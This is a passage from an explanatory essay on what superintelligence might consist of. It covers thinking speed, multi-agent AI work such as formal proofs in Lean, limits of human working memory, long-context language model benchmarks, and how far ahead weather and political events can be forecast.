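Von Hippel doesn't think this defeats Aaronson's argument. A century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, which Einstein would not have produced alone in the same time. If the AI simulated a population of scientists, with new geniuses arriving as the problems changed, the argument would work again. Aaronson had already added fast versions of von Neumann, the mathematician Ramanujan and Jane Austen, and thousands of copies of each. With those additions, the example relies on a large and varied group of minds as well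 as on speed.

### Faster than what?

Being a thousand times faster only matters relative to something else. Hutter considers an agent that observes its world, thinks and acts. He asks what happens if we speed up the agent, the world, or both.

Suppose the agent can carry out *n* steps of calculation between one event and the next. If only the agent speeds up by a factor of *k*, it has *kn* steps, so it can reflect for longer on everything it observes and should make better decisions. If only the world speeds up, the agent has *n*/*k* steps. It learns more between decisions but has less time to think, so its decisions are better informed but less well reasoned. That can still be an improvement, for example when the agent would otherwise be waiting for slow colleagues. If both speed up together, the agent still has *n* steps and makes the same decisions, and nobody inside that world could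 notice the change. If they could see outside it, everything there would appear to slow down, but the people would seem no less clever.

The finance minister announces her reform on a Friday evening and has to be ready when the banks open on Monday morning. If she and her staff could think a hundred times faster, they would have the equivalent of more than eight months to prepare. If the depositors, unions and currency traders sped up by the same factor, she would have no more of an advantage over them than an ordinary weekend gives her.

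The minister would also have only Friday's figures to work with during those eight months. A scientist waiting for an experiment is in the same position. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what any agent can do with limited information, although he calls this much less clear than the limit for an agent with plenty of information and too little time to process it.

Hutter also asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but takes longer. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players can differ only in speed. But many search and planning programs find better answers if they run for longer, so a faster computer improves their decisions whenever there is a deadline. Someone who saw only what the minister did on Monday couldn't tell whether she was a better thinker or just a faster one. Hutter therefore finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between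 speed and intelligence. Without the deadline, the two are distinct again, as they are for the dog.

### Which work divides

Adding more minds doesn't make any one of them faster or better, and whether it helps the group depends on how the work can be divided. Hutter thinks a larger society might invent more in a given year, but sees no clear connection between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

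The time a team needs depends on the total hours of work, W, and the hours taken by the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, D. A team of N equally fast workers needs at least W/N hours to do all the work, and at least D hours because extra workers can't shorten the chain. Once the team is larger than W/D, adding people doesn't help.

The minister could ask a hundred clerks to find out how many of ten thousand wage contracts are tied to the dollar. Each clerk can read a hundred contracts without talking to the others, so the job takes about a hundredth of the time one clerk would need. The clerks can't divide up the question of what floating the currency does to wages, what the unions then do, and what that does to the banks, because each answer depends on the one before. One person thinking ten times faster will answer that question ten times sooner, but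 ten people thinking at normal speed will not.

*Superintelligence 5* concludes from this that a single mind with the same total capacity as a collective should be able to do anything the collective can, at least as well, because it can do the parts one after another without spending time on communication. One objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. The reply in the notes is that a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times. But speed alone wouldn't be enough for this, because the system would also have to remember what each approach had found and relate the results.

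The history of science shows how uncertain the benefit of having more thinkers can be. In the discussion below the notes, one participant claims that the number of scientists probably grew by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances stayed about the same. He blames organisation, since no scientific community can read most of what its members write. A physicist who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, replies that the problems have become harder. He says the first experiments on graphene were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, and every experiment since has been harder. He also asks whether anyone believes that science would keep up its present pace with as few scientists as in the 1700s. This is a good reply, and lists of "significant" advances are also a poor measure, because they tend to include about the same number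 of names from each generation.

### The enormous theorem

In October 2026 a company called Axiom Math reported one of the clearest successes so far for thinking in numbers, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's engineers and mathematicians, rewrote it in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

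Before the agents began, Axiom's staff divided the proof into 108 milestones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues include this plan in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) adds that there were about 380 smaller tasks. Lead agents broke down the difficult arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean code. When an agent needed a result that was still unproved, it asked another agent to prove it.

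A long proof looks hard to divide among agents, because later theorems depend on earlier ones. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalised part of the same classification in 30,298 definitions and theorems. The longest chain of dependencies among them has 458 levels, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the project. If every item took equally long and had to wait for everything it depends on, W/D would be about 66, so even a thousand agents could be at most about 66 times faster than one. In tests by Nie and colleagues, working in parallel made proof construction 4.2 times faster.

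Agents can avoid much of this waiting when they formalize a proof that humans have already written. Once somebody has stated a theorem precisely, an agent can use it in a later proof before anyone has proved it in Lean, because Lean accepts a placeholder for the missing proof. Agents can then work on all 458 levels at once. This works only because the original mathematicians had already found which intermediate theorems are true and lead to the final result. Someone looking for a new proof doesn't know what the later steps will need until the earlier ones have worked or failed.

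Lean also checks the results, so the agents don't have to trust or even read each other's work. This removes much of the effort of communicating. A ministry has no program that can check whether the section on the unions is correct.

The way an error in the published proof was repaired supports this explanation. The agents found 34 noteworthy deviations from the literature that Axiom had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where, according to Huxiu, they found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 article. This left the agents without a route to follow. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and human mathematicians devised a new route from a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976. The AI system then proved the new theorem that this route required. This one incident can't show, though, that the agents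 wouldn't have found a route themselves in time.

### When numbers are not enough, and when they are

Even work that is easy to divide among many agents needs organising. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Early attempts had failed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University research group behind the platform the agents used, reports that without a shared map of what depended on what, the agents lost track and duplicated work.

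*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the exercise two months later with 1,000 agents, which finished in 28.7 hours. That is about nine times faster, with more than ten times as many agents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents, because the second team also used a newer model and started with 47 results that the first had already proved. It also used only a third as much output, so better thinking may explain as much of the gain as the extra agents do.

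Using more agents can also help with unfamiliar problems. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the same problem and shared their notes in a common folder. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a team that communicated did as well as four times as many agents working separately, and teams could reliably solve a task that no single agent could. In another experiment, agents had to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Four agents that shared their findings got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

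In these problems, as in formal proofs, the agents could tell when they were getting closer. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when there is no clear measure of progress, or when the agents have little computing power. Many of the minister's problems have no such measure. For example, she won't know for a year whether floating the currency was a good idea.

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability. A result from September 2026 counts against him. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours, which adds up to about a hundred years across all the agents. The problem was open, so they had no finished human proof to copy. But weaker agents would probably not have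 solved it in the same total time, and the total doesn't show how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the ability of each. The same difficulty arises with Aaronson's thousands of fast Einsteins.

### What quality might consist of

Speed and numbers both multiply what a mind can already do, which Bostrom calls "quality". His analogies with animals persuade many people that quality exists, but they don't help anyone build or measure it. Foresight, working memory and deliberation are proposed components of quality, and the examples above can be used to test them.

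Davis's scientist had all the time he could want, but he didn't deliberate. A thousand years of restating his objections to atoms would be no better than the minister's three weeks of lying awake. A faster mind can take more steps in the same time, but speed doesn't ensure that it uses later steps to correct earlier ones.

Limited working memory is a plausible explanation for why a collective can miss connections. A shared folder helps only if some agent reads both relevant facts and considers them together. The repair of the Unbalanced Group Theorem may have required this, since somebody had to connect a gap in a 1986 article with a theory from ten years earlier. But it may equally have depended on Lyons and Solomon's long experience, which is stored knowledge rather than working memory.

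Foresight better describes what Einstein lacked in his later decades. He reasoned carefully and had ample ability, but he misjudged where his work would lead. Choosing a research problem involves predicting which ideas will be fruitful, and a faster Einstein with the same judgement would have gone further down the same path.

It is harder to say why the dog can't do algebra. The dog can't keep many things in mind at once, plans only a little way ahead and doesn't check its own reasoning, and any of these could be the reason. Its lack of language may matter more than all three. Von Hippel singles out the young Einstein's willingness to take other people's mathematics seriously as physics, which is closer to taste than to foresight, working memory or deliberation.

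## Holding more considerations in mind at once

Limited working memory may be part of why dogs can't do algebra, but human working memory is small too. Psychologists have measured its limit since the 1950s, and an adult can hold only about four separate items at once. A machine that held forty would be far ahead of us on that measure, though it is less clear how useful the extra capacity would be.

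### From seven items to four

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) discussed two kinds of experiment that seemed to produce the well-known limit of seven. In one kind, people heard a tone and had to identify it as a member of a known set. They never confused two or three tones but often made mistakes with five or more, and they could reliably sort tones into only about six classes, however many tones the experimenter used. The limit was about five classes for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. In the other kind, people repeated a list immediately after hearing it and managed about seven items. Miller suspected that the match between the two limits was a coincidence.

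Miller cared more about a way round the limit, which is to group several items into a single *chunk*. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) gives the example of the letters "fbicbsibmirs". An American who notices the FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in them has four items to remember instead of twelve. Miller reports that Sidney Smith taught himself to translate strings of noughts and ones into ordinary numbers, and could then repeat about forty binary digits in a row. Grouped in fives, forty binary digits make only eight numbers between 0 and 31.

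People group items into chunks without being asked, so recalling seven digits doesn't show that working memory can hold seven separate items. Cowan therefore collected experiments that made grouping difficult. Some showed a large array too briefly for anyone to organise it, and others had people repeat one word aloud while the list was presented. The average then fell to between three and five chunks, with individuals ranging from about two to six. Cowan guesses that people usually recall about seven items because most adults can quickly form three chunks of three but often run out of time before they complete all nine.

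Psychologists still argue about why working memory is limited. On one theory, memory traces fade within about two seconds unless people keep rehearsing them. Cowan objects that people recall about four items from a brief display whether they see it or hear it, although hearing takes at least four times as long to reach that number. Cowan thinks the limit lies in attention and applies to every kind of material. In *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott (2024) conclude that teachers can't double how much students hold in mind by putting half the information into pictures and half into words.

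### How many variables people can relate

The finance minister has to not only remember exporters, banks and the treasury but also work out how they affect each other. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposes measuring working memory by the number of variables a person can relate in a single step. Counting a box of peas involves hundreds of items but is easy, because each step involves so few. The paper's example sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but most readers can't say straight away who met whom. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.) The reader has to work out the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two at once, because each depends on the others.

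They first estimated the limit by asking thirty academics and graduate students for the most complicated statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. Ten people said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) reports a proper test with thirty academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data used. For each problem, participants saw a bar chart of invented results on an everyday topic and had to complete a description of it. In a two-way problem, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones. A three-way problem adds that this difference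 between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones. A four-way problem might add that the increase from plain to iced is greater for rich cakes than for low-fat ones.

Nobody can solve these problems one variable at a time, because each part of the description depends on the rest. To make sure the harder problems weren't simply longer, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that together had the same number of bars and about as much text. They compared four-way problems with pairs of three-way problems in the same way.

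Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. A press release from the University of Queensland (2005) quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford was more worried about people who don't go back. Someone with too many variables to consider, in firefighting for instance, may switch to a simplified version of the problem and make the wrong decision.

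Performance falls less steeply from three to four variables than this suggests. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave similar problems to 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions. Both three-way problems were solved by 63 students, and both four-way problems by 50. About 84% of individual answers were correct on the three-way problems and 72% on the four-way problems, and the average time rose from 52 to 65 seconds. The study had no five-way problems, so the evidence for the collapse at five comes from the thirty people in the original experiment.

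The "four" in these results doesn't always refer to the same thing, either. The 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction relates four variables, while the 2005 experiment treats a four-way interaction as a problem with four variables. Cowan counts chunks in storage. Halford, Wilson and Phillips think that storing and relating have separate limits, but Cowan thinks that both depend on one limit, because it would be odd for two unrelated limits to be the same number. The evidence is good enough to say that people can relate only a handful of things at once, but not to give an exact number.

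### Chunking and its price

Physicists routinely think about things with far more than four parts, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips explain how. Velocity relates three variables, since it is distance divided by time, but a driver can chunk them into one, the position of a needle on a dial. Acceleration is the change in velocity over time, and once it is also chunked into one variable, force is just mass times acceleration. A student can go from distances and times to forces without relating more than four things in one step.

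The drawback is that a chunk hides its contents. A driver who knows only that the needle is at 60 can't work out what would happen to the speed if the distance rose and the time fell. To do that, the driver has to unpack velocity into its three variables again, and they take up three places in working memory. The minister has the same problem with inflation. A rate of 8% could mean that every price has risen by 8%, or that fuel, on which households spend 8% of their money, has doubled in price while everything else has stayed the same. These call for different policies, but the minister can't tell from the rate alone which one has happened.

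Experts can break their chunks into parts when they need to, but they have to notice the need. *Planning Following Stroke*, a paper on how brain damage affects planning, assumes that people use the simplest representation that is good enough for the task. This saves effort, but the representation may no longer be good enough when the task changes.

Chunks also take time to learn, and they form only when the same things repeatedly occur together. A firefighter who has seen many garage fires recognises the next one immediately and knows what to do, but a minister may reform a currency only once in her life. Experience therefore helps people work around the limit best in familiar situations, and they face it again in unfamiliar ones.

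### Larger mental simulations

When experts don't recognise a situation, they often imagine how it might develop. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how people such as firefighters make decisions, found that these mental simulations usually contain no more than about three causal factors and six transitions, or steps from one state to the next. Klein suspects that working memory sets the limit. Sotala (2016) uses this finding in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* to argue that a machine with a larger working memory could run much larger simulations and so make better predictions.

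Klein describes a professor who predicted how Poland would change from socialism to a market economy. He used three variables, the rates of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and was roughly right. Less expert forecasters named only inflation and unemployment, didn't simulate anything, and mostly followed their ideology.

The professor expected the government to start closing unproductive industries after about six months, and unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%. Unemployment rose more slowly than that. The professor thought this was because the government was less ruthless than it had promised, and because factories that made a profit overall kept their loss-making divisions open.

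Sotala points out that such an explicit model is easy to correct, since the forecaster can add the government's caution as a fourth variable next time. People who weigh more factors usually lose this advantage. Sotala cites a superforecaster (one of the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament) who had to judge in 2014 whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production. The forecaster considered the country's large reserves, its need for money to pay for social spending, and its inability to control the causes of the falling price, and concluded "Feels no-ish, 80%". This was correct, but nobody could inspect or revise the rules that had turned the three considerations into 80%.

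Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, but only those a programmer has prepared. Sotala expects that a mind able to combine any of its knowledge on that scale would need considerably more memory and computing power than these models use.

The Polish example doesn't clearly favor large simulations, though, because three variables were enough for a fairly good forecast. If Halford is right, the professor also had room for a fourth, but left out the government's caution because it hadn't seemed important. A machine that could hold forty variables could have added caution and thirty-six others, but it would still have needed a reason to consider caution. Sotala accepts that a large gain in accuracy may not require many more variables. If so, a small increase in working memory looks more valuable and a huge one less necessary.

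### Four factors and twenty

The case for a large working memory looks strongest when we count combinations. Suppose the minister can float the currency, convert firms' dollar debts into local money, borrow abroad to support the banks, and close the banks for a week. These four measures make 6 pairs and 11 combinations of two or more, while twenty measures would make 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations. In general, *n* measures make n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more.

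The combinations matter when measures change each other's effects. If the minister doesn't float the currency, she will spend the foreign loan defending the old rate. If she floats it without converting the debts, firms that owe dollars will go bankrupt. If she converts the debts without the loan, the banks will go bankrupt, because they still owe dollars but now collect only local money. If she doesn't close the banks, depositors will empty them before the loan arrives. Assume that any incomplete package leaves the country worse off than doing nothing, while all four measures together leave it better off. An adviser who considers the measures only singly, in pairs and in threes will reject all 14 of those packages, and may reasonably conclude that none of the measures helps.

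Even so, if the minister understands why the partial packages fail, she can find the answer step by step, without keeping everything in mind at once. Floating endangers the firms, so she converts their debts. That endangers the banks, so she borrows. The loan takes a week to arrive, so she closes the banks. No step relates more than two or three things. Halford, Wilson and Phillips call this *segmentation*, and it is how people do long multiplication.

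They add that someone has to understand a problem's structure before dividing it into steps. They illustrate this with a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Each calculation is trivial. Five days before Friday is Sunday, which is the day before yesterday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. It is harder to decide which calculation to do first, because we have to relate nearly all the puzzle's parts at once. We can learn a procedure from somebody else, but only for problems somebody has already understood.

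Some problems can't be divided without losing information, and the same paper gives a test for this. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. We can store this as two lists, one of who played what and one of what was played where, and recover the three facts from the lists. Now add that Mark also played soccer at the school. The two lists then imply that John played soccer at the school, which is not one of the facts. The other two ways of splitting the facts also produce false statements, so we now have to keep person, game and place together.

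A larger working memory would help most with problems like this one, and with problems that nobody has yet learned to break into smaller parts. A mind that could hold a hundred factors at once would also have to be good at ignoring nearly all their combinations, because there are about 10³⁰ of them, too many for any computer to go through.

### Several streams of attention

A person who stops to investigate one part of a question risks losing track of the whole. Sotala suggests that a machine could avoid this by having several streams of attention at once. Sotala starts from LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which small programs compete to determine what the system attends to. The winners broadcast their information to the rest of the system, which then chooses a single action.

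Sotala proposes running more than one stream of thought at once. For the question about Saudi Arabia, one stream could investigate the country's finances while another looked into the causes of the oil price. Each stream would have its own workspace but store what it learned in a shared memory. A supervising stream would keep track of the overall question, judge how well the others were doing and decide how much computing each should get.

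Teams of human forecasters give some idea of how much holding more considerations in mind might help. On an error scale from 0 to 2, teams in the forecasting tournament scored lower than individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 after the first year and by 0.02 to 0.08 after the second. Sotala thinks machines could gain more, because each human member had to read much of the same material and could share it only as fast as people write and read.

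However, streams that report to a supervisor resemble a collective of separate minds and could fail in the same way. If one stream reports that the exporters will cope and another that the banks will cope, each report is a chunk, and neither would show the minister's loop back to inflation. A shared memory, like the agents' shared folder, helps only if some stream connects the details of one investigation to those of the other. Several streams can therefore supply a large working memory with material, but they don't replace it.

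### Notes, computers and colleagues

The minister could write her twenty factors on a whiteboard. If she and her staff spent ten minutes on each of the 190 pairs, they would finish in about 32 hours. At the same rate, one person would need about 87 years of full-time work to consider all of the million combinations, but a large ministry could do it in a year. The physicist David Deutsch, among others, thinks that external memory makes the size of our own memory unimportant.

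In the experiments on interactions, Du and Sun left the text and charts on the screen until each student had answered, so nobody had to memorise anything, but accuracy still fell as the number of variables rose. People who have the information in writing don't have to remember the facts, but they still have to work out how the facts relate. The students took only about a minute per problem, though, so the experiments don't show how well they would have done with pencil, paper and a few hours.

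Computers compensate for limited working memory better than notes do, because they can relate variables as well as store them. A central bank's economic model can calculate how a devaluation affects exporters, banks and the treasury together, and would easily find the minister's loop. But somebody has to put the links into the model first. A model that doesn't represent bank failures will predict none after a devaluation, and its users may not notice the gap, just as Halford's overloaded worker may not notice how much simpler the problem has become.

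Aids therefore extend human working memory a long way when people already know the structure of a problem, as they do in much of the work of governments and companies. Aids help less with working out that structure, which is where a machine with a larger working memory would have its clearest advantage, especially when there is no time to build a model. A well-organised ministry with a year to prepare might do almost as well.

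### Capacity and relevance

Sotala warns that a machine's working memory may not be as easy to enlarge as a computer's memory. If we simulated a human brain on a computer, adding memory chips would not give it a larger working memory, because the limit would be part of the brain we had copied. Some psychologists think that people with better working memories are mainly better at telling relevant from irrelevant information. If so, the difference may come from how the brain is organised, which is closer to software than to hardware.

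Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle call it one of the most robust findings in the field that working memory capacity strongly predicts the ability to solve novel problems. This may be because people who can hold more items in mind can consider more of the problem at once. It could also be because a general ability to control attention, which many theories include in working memory, improves scores on tests of both memory and problem solving. In that case, we would expect little improvement from giving a mind room for more items without better control over which items it holds.

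Halford, Wilson and Phillips give another reason why greater capacity might require a lot of computing resources. In one kind of artificial neural network, a relation among *k* items needs about nᵏ⁺¹ units, where *n* is the number of units that represent each item. If *n* is 10, a relation between two items needs 1,000 units and a relation among four needs 100,000, whereas two separate relations between two items need only 2,000 in total. A relation among twenty items would need 10²¹. This is only one design, and a machine doesn't have to represent every possible combination in advance. But if the brain does something similar, it would explain why humans evolved to relate only a handful of items at once.

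Today's language models mostly compare pieces of text two at a time and build up larger combinations over many layers of processing. This takes less computation than comparing larger groups directly, so the models can take in a great deal of text. However, they may not build the combination a question depends on.

### Whether a narrow channel is useful

The human limit may be partly an advantage. In *Living Together* (2017), the computer scientist Neil Lawrence notes that the brain does a vast amount of computing, but a person can put only something like a hundred bits a second into words, while computers exchange billions. He suggests that this imbalance between computing and communicating helped to shape human intelligence, because people who can communicate so little have to convey the gist of things, which rewards useful abstractions.

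This argument is about communication between minds, but a similar one applies within a mind. Physicists needed the concept of velocity partly because they couldn't think about every distance and every time at once. A machine that could do this might predict where each object will be without forming the concept, and then fail to predict a new kind of motion. Klein's research on experts fits this worry. Novices, rather than experts, tried to reason carefully through all the options, and they often did badly because they didn't know which facts mattered.

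However, other things besides a small working memory also push a mind towards abstraction. Sotala points out that neural networks learn general features from their data without being told to, and can then make decisions from a few cues, as experts do. A network has limited data and a limited number of connections, so it can't store every case separately, however much text it can take in at once. Developers could also build a narrow channel into a machine that otherwise has a wide one. Lawrence gives a good reason to think that our limits helped us form concepts, but a mind that already has those concepts wouldn't necessarily think worse with a larger working memory.

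### Relating facts across a long context

Language models can be used to test some of this because their context windows, the amount of text they can process at once, have grown so much. By 2025, several could take in hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and some a million, which is more text than *War and Peace*. In the simplest test, researchers hide one sentence in a long document and ask the model to find it. Leading models became nearly perfect at this, but finding a sentence is more like looking something up than holding it in mind.

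*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by removing the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence, which make the sentence easy to find. The hidden sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the text with its knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 99.3% of the time with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score at that length, although it was well within the context windows their developers advertised.

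The answer in that test still depended on a single sentence. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that depend on the whole text, such as which category of message is most common in a long series. The model has to classify each message and then combine the results. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the best models of that year, all scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

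The closest test to the minister's problem is in *Recursive Language Models* by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025). They changed the *Oolong* questions so that the model had to list every pair of users who together met some condition, so the work grew with the number of pairs. GPT-5 scored less than 0.1% on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong pairs. The difficulty of writing out such a long list may explain part of this failure, but a model that could use all of the text at once should have found some of the pairs.

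The same researchers then stored the text outside the model's context window and let GPT-5 write small programs to search it, divide it up and pass the pieces to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The score rose to 58%. This supports the sceptics who think notes and computers matter more than memory, since GPT-5 hadn't changed and its helper was a weaker model. The setup also resembles Sotala's proposal, in which a main stream sends out others and combines what they find. The task suited this method because a program can check pairs one by one once somebody has specified the condition.

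All of these models are more than a year old, and their successors have improved so much at other tasks that the scores probably understate what current systems can do. The difference between finding a fact and relating many facts is likely to outlast any particular score. The size of a context window is therefore only an upper limit on a model's working memory, because a model may fail to connect facts that all fit within the window.

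AI systems can nevertheless do work that would not fit into a window of that size. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, that is about five million tokens. Programmers write software in separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of it at once, and tests can show when two parts no longer work together. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can manage a very large task by dividing it, but little evidence of how many interacting facts a model can relate when a task can't be divided.

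## Predicting further into the future

Foresight is limited by the world as well as by the mind. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead a forecast remains better than a guess from past frequencies, and it varies enormously. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but even a mind that could relate a hundred facts at once would not know which days next month will be wet.

### Why forecasts get worse with distance

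In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's estimate of today's state is off by ε₀, the forecast for t days ahead will be off by about ε₀ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful once its error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε₀)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 a day, and the initial error is 1% of what is tolerable. The horizon is then ln(100)/0.35, or about 13 days. Measuring today's state ten times more accurately extends it to about 20 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, less than 7 days. To predict 60 days ahead, we would have to measure ten million times more accurately than at the start.

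The formula does not include the forecaster's intelligence. The growth rate is a property of the system, and the initial error depends largely on the instruments. With the same data, a more intelligent forecaster could still do better by building a better model, since mistakes in the model add new errors every day. It could also estimate today's state more accurately, for example by noticing that one thermometer's reading differs from all those nearby. If better reasoning cut the initial error from 4% of what is tolerable to 1%, the horizon would rise from about 9 days to 13. But once the forecaster has used everything in the data, thinking longer or faster would not improve the forecast.

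In real systems, better measurement can extend forecasts by less than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest features of the weather grow fastest. In that case λ rises as the remaining errors get smaller, and each improvement in measurement gains less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed about 13 days, however good the instruments become.

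### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. The more recent estimates it cites are only a little longer. In one, cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others are 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

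Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They made 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they ran the model, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Ten days ahead, forecasts from the adjusted states had 86% less squared error than ordinary ones. They also fitted 61 forecasts to 32 days of weather. In these, useful skill at predicting large-scale pressure patterns lasted 27.5 days, and some detectable skill lasted 33 days.

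Finding the best starting state for 1 March required the weather for the rest of March, which nobody has in real time. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present the result only as proof that such starting states exist. Nearly all of the skill also falls within the period they fitted the forecasts to. Forecasts fitted to only 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. That is about 16 days after the last weather used in the fitting, which is close to the traditional limit.

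The experiment still suggests that large-scale weather patterns are predictable for longer than two weeks. A starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, so it can't store the answer, and GraphCast had to generate the rest from what it had learned about the atmosphere. But some of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's own mistakes rather than for errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different model, its error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

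Finding such a state without hindsight looks very hard. In GraphCast, the difference between two nearly identical starting states doubles about once a day, and at that rate it would grow about 17-million-fold in 24 days. Vonich and Hakim had to switch to more precise computer arithmetic to fit more than 14 days. A superintelligence with today's weather stations could probably forecast better than today's models, but it couldn't recover details the stations never recorded.

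Forecasts can reach further ahead when the question is less specific. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) reports slight skill at predicting one- or two-week averages four to six weeks ahead. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) explains that climate forecasts can reach decades ahead because slow changes in ocean, land and ice drive the long-term trends. Similarly, the finance minister can't know on which morning a run on her currency will start, but if she has $20 billion in reserves and loses $2 billion a month, she can predict that she won't be able to defend the exchange rate for more than about ten months.

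### Forecasting politics

Nobody knows how fast errors grow in human affairs, or even whether they grow exponentially, so researchers measure how well people forecast. The usual measure is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities given to the two outcomes, where the correct probability is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other. Forecasters in one tournament predicted whether Greece would remain in the European Union through 1 June 2012. It did, so a forecaster who had said 90% scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If Greece had left, the same forecast would have scored 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

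*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score alone doesn't show that the forecaster knew anything about the individual questions. If the events happen 5% of the time, a person who always says 5% will average a score of 0.095 without reading the questions. This is why the definition of the prediction horizon compares a forecast with a base-rate guess.

The question about Greece was one that the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked its volunteers. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that at the end of the first year, the project's best participants, the superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. Someone who always gave the true outcome a 65% chance would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57% would score 0.37.

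The project picked its superforecasters for their first-year results, so luck probably explains part of that gap. But that luck should not have lasted into the second year, and their score still improved to 0.07 by the end of it. Easier questions may explain some of the improvement. Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they also did better than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information.

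The superforecasters' forecasts of events 300 days away were at least as accurate as other people's forecasts of events 100 days away. In the weather example, tripling a 13-day horizon would take measurements ten thousand times more accurate, but the superforecasters read much the same news as everyone else. So the other forecasters must have lost accuracy through their own mistakes as well as the unpredictability of events. This doesn't mean the superforecasters' horizon was three times as long, because if accuracy declines slowly with distance, even a small lead in accuracy lets a forecaster match others from many days further away.

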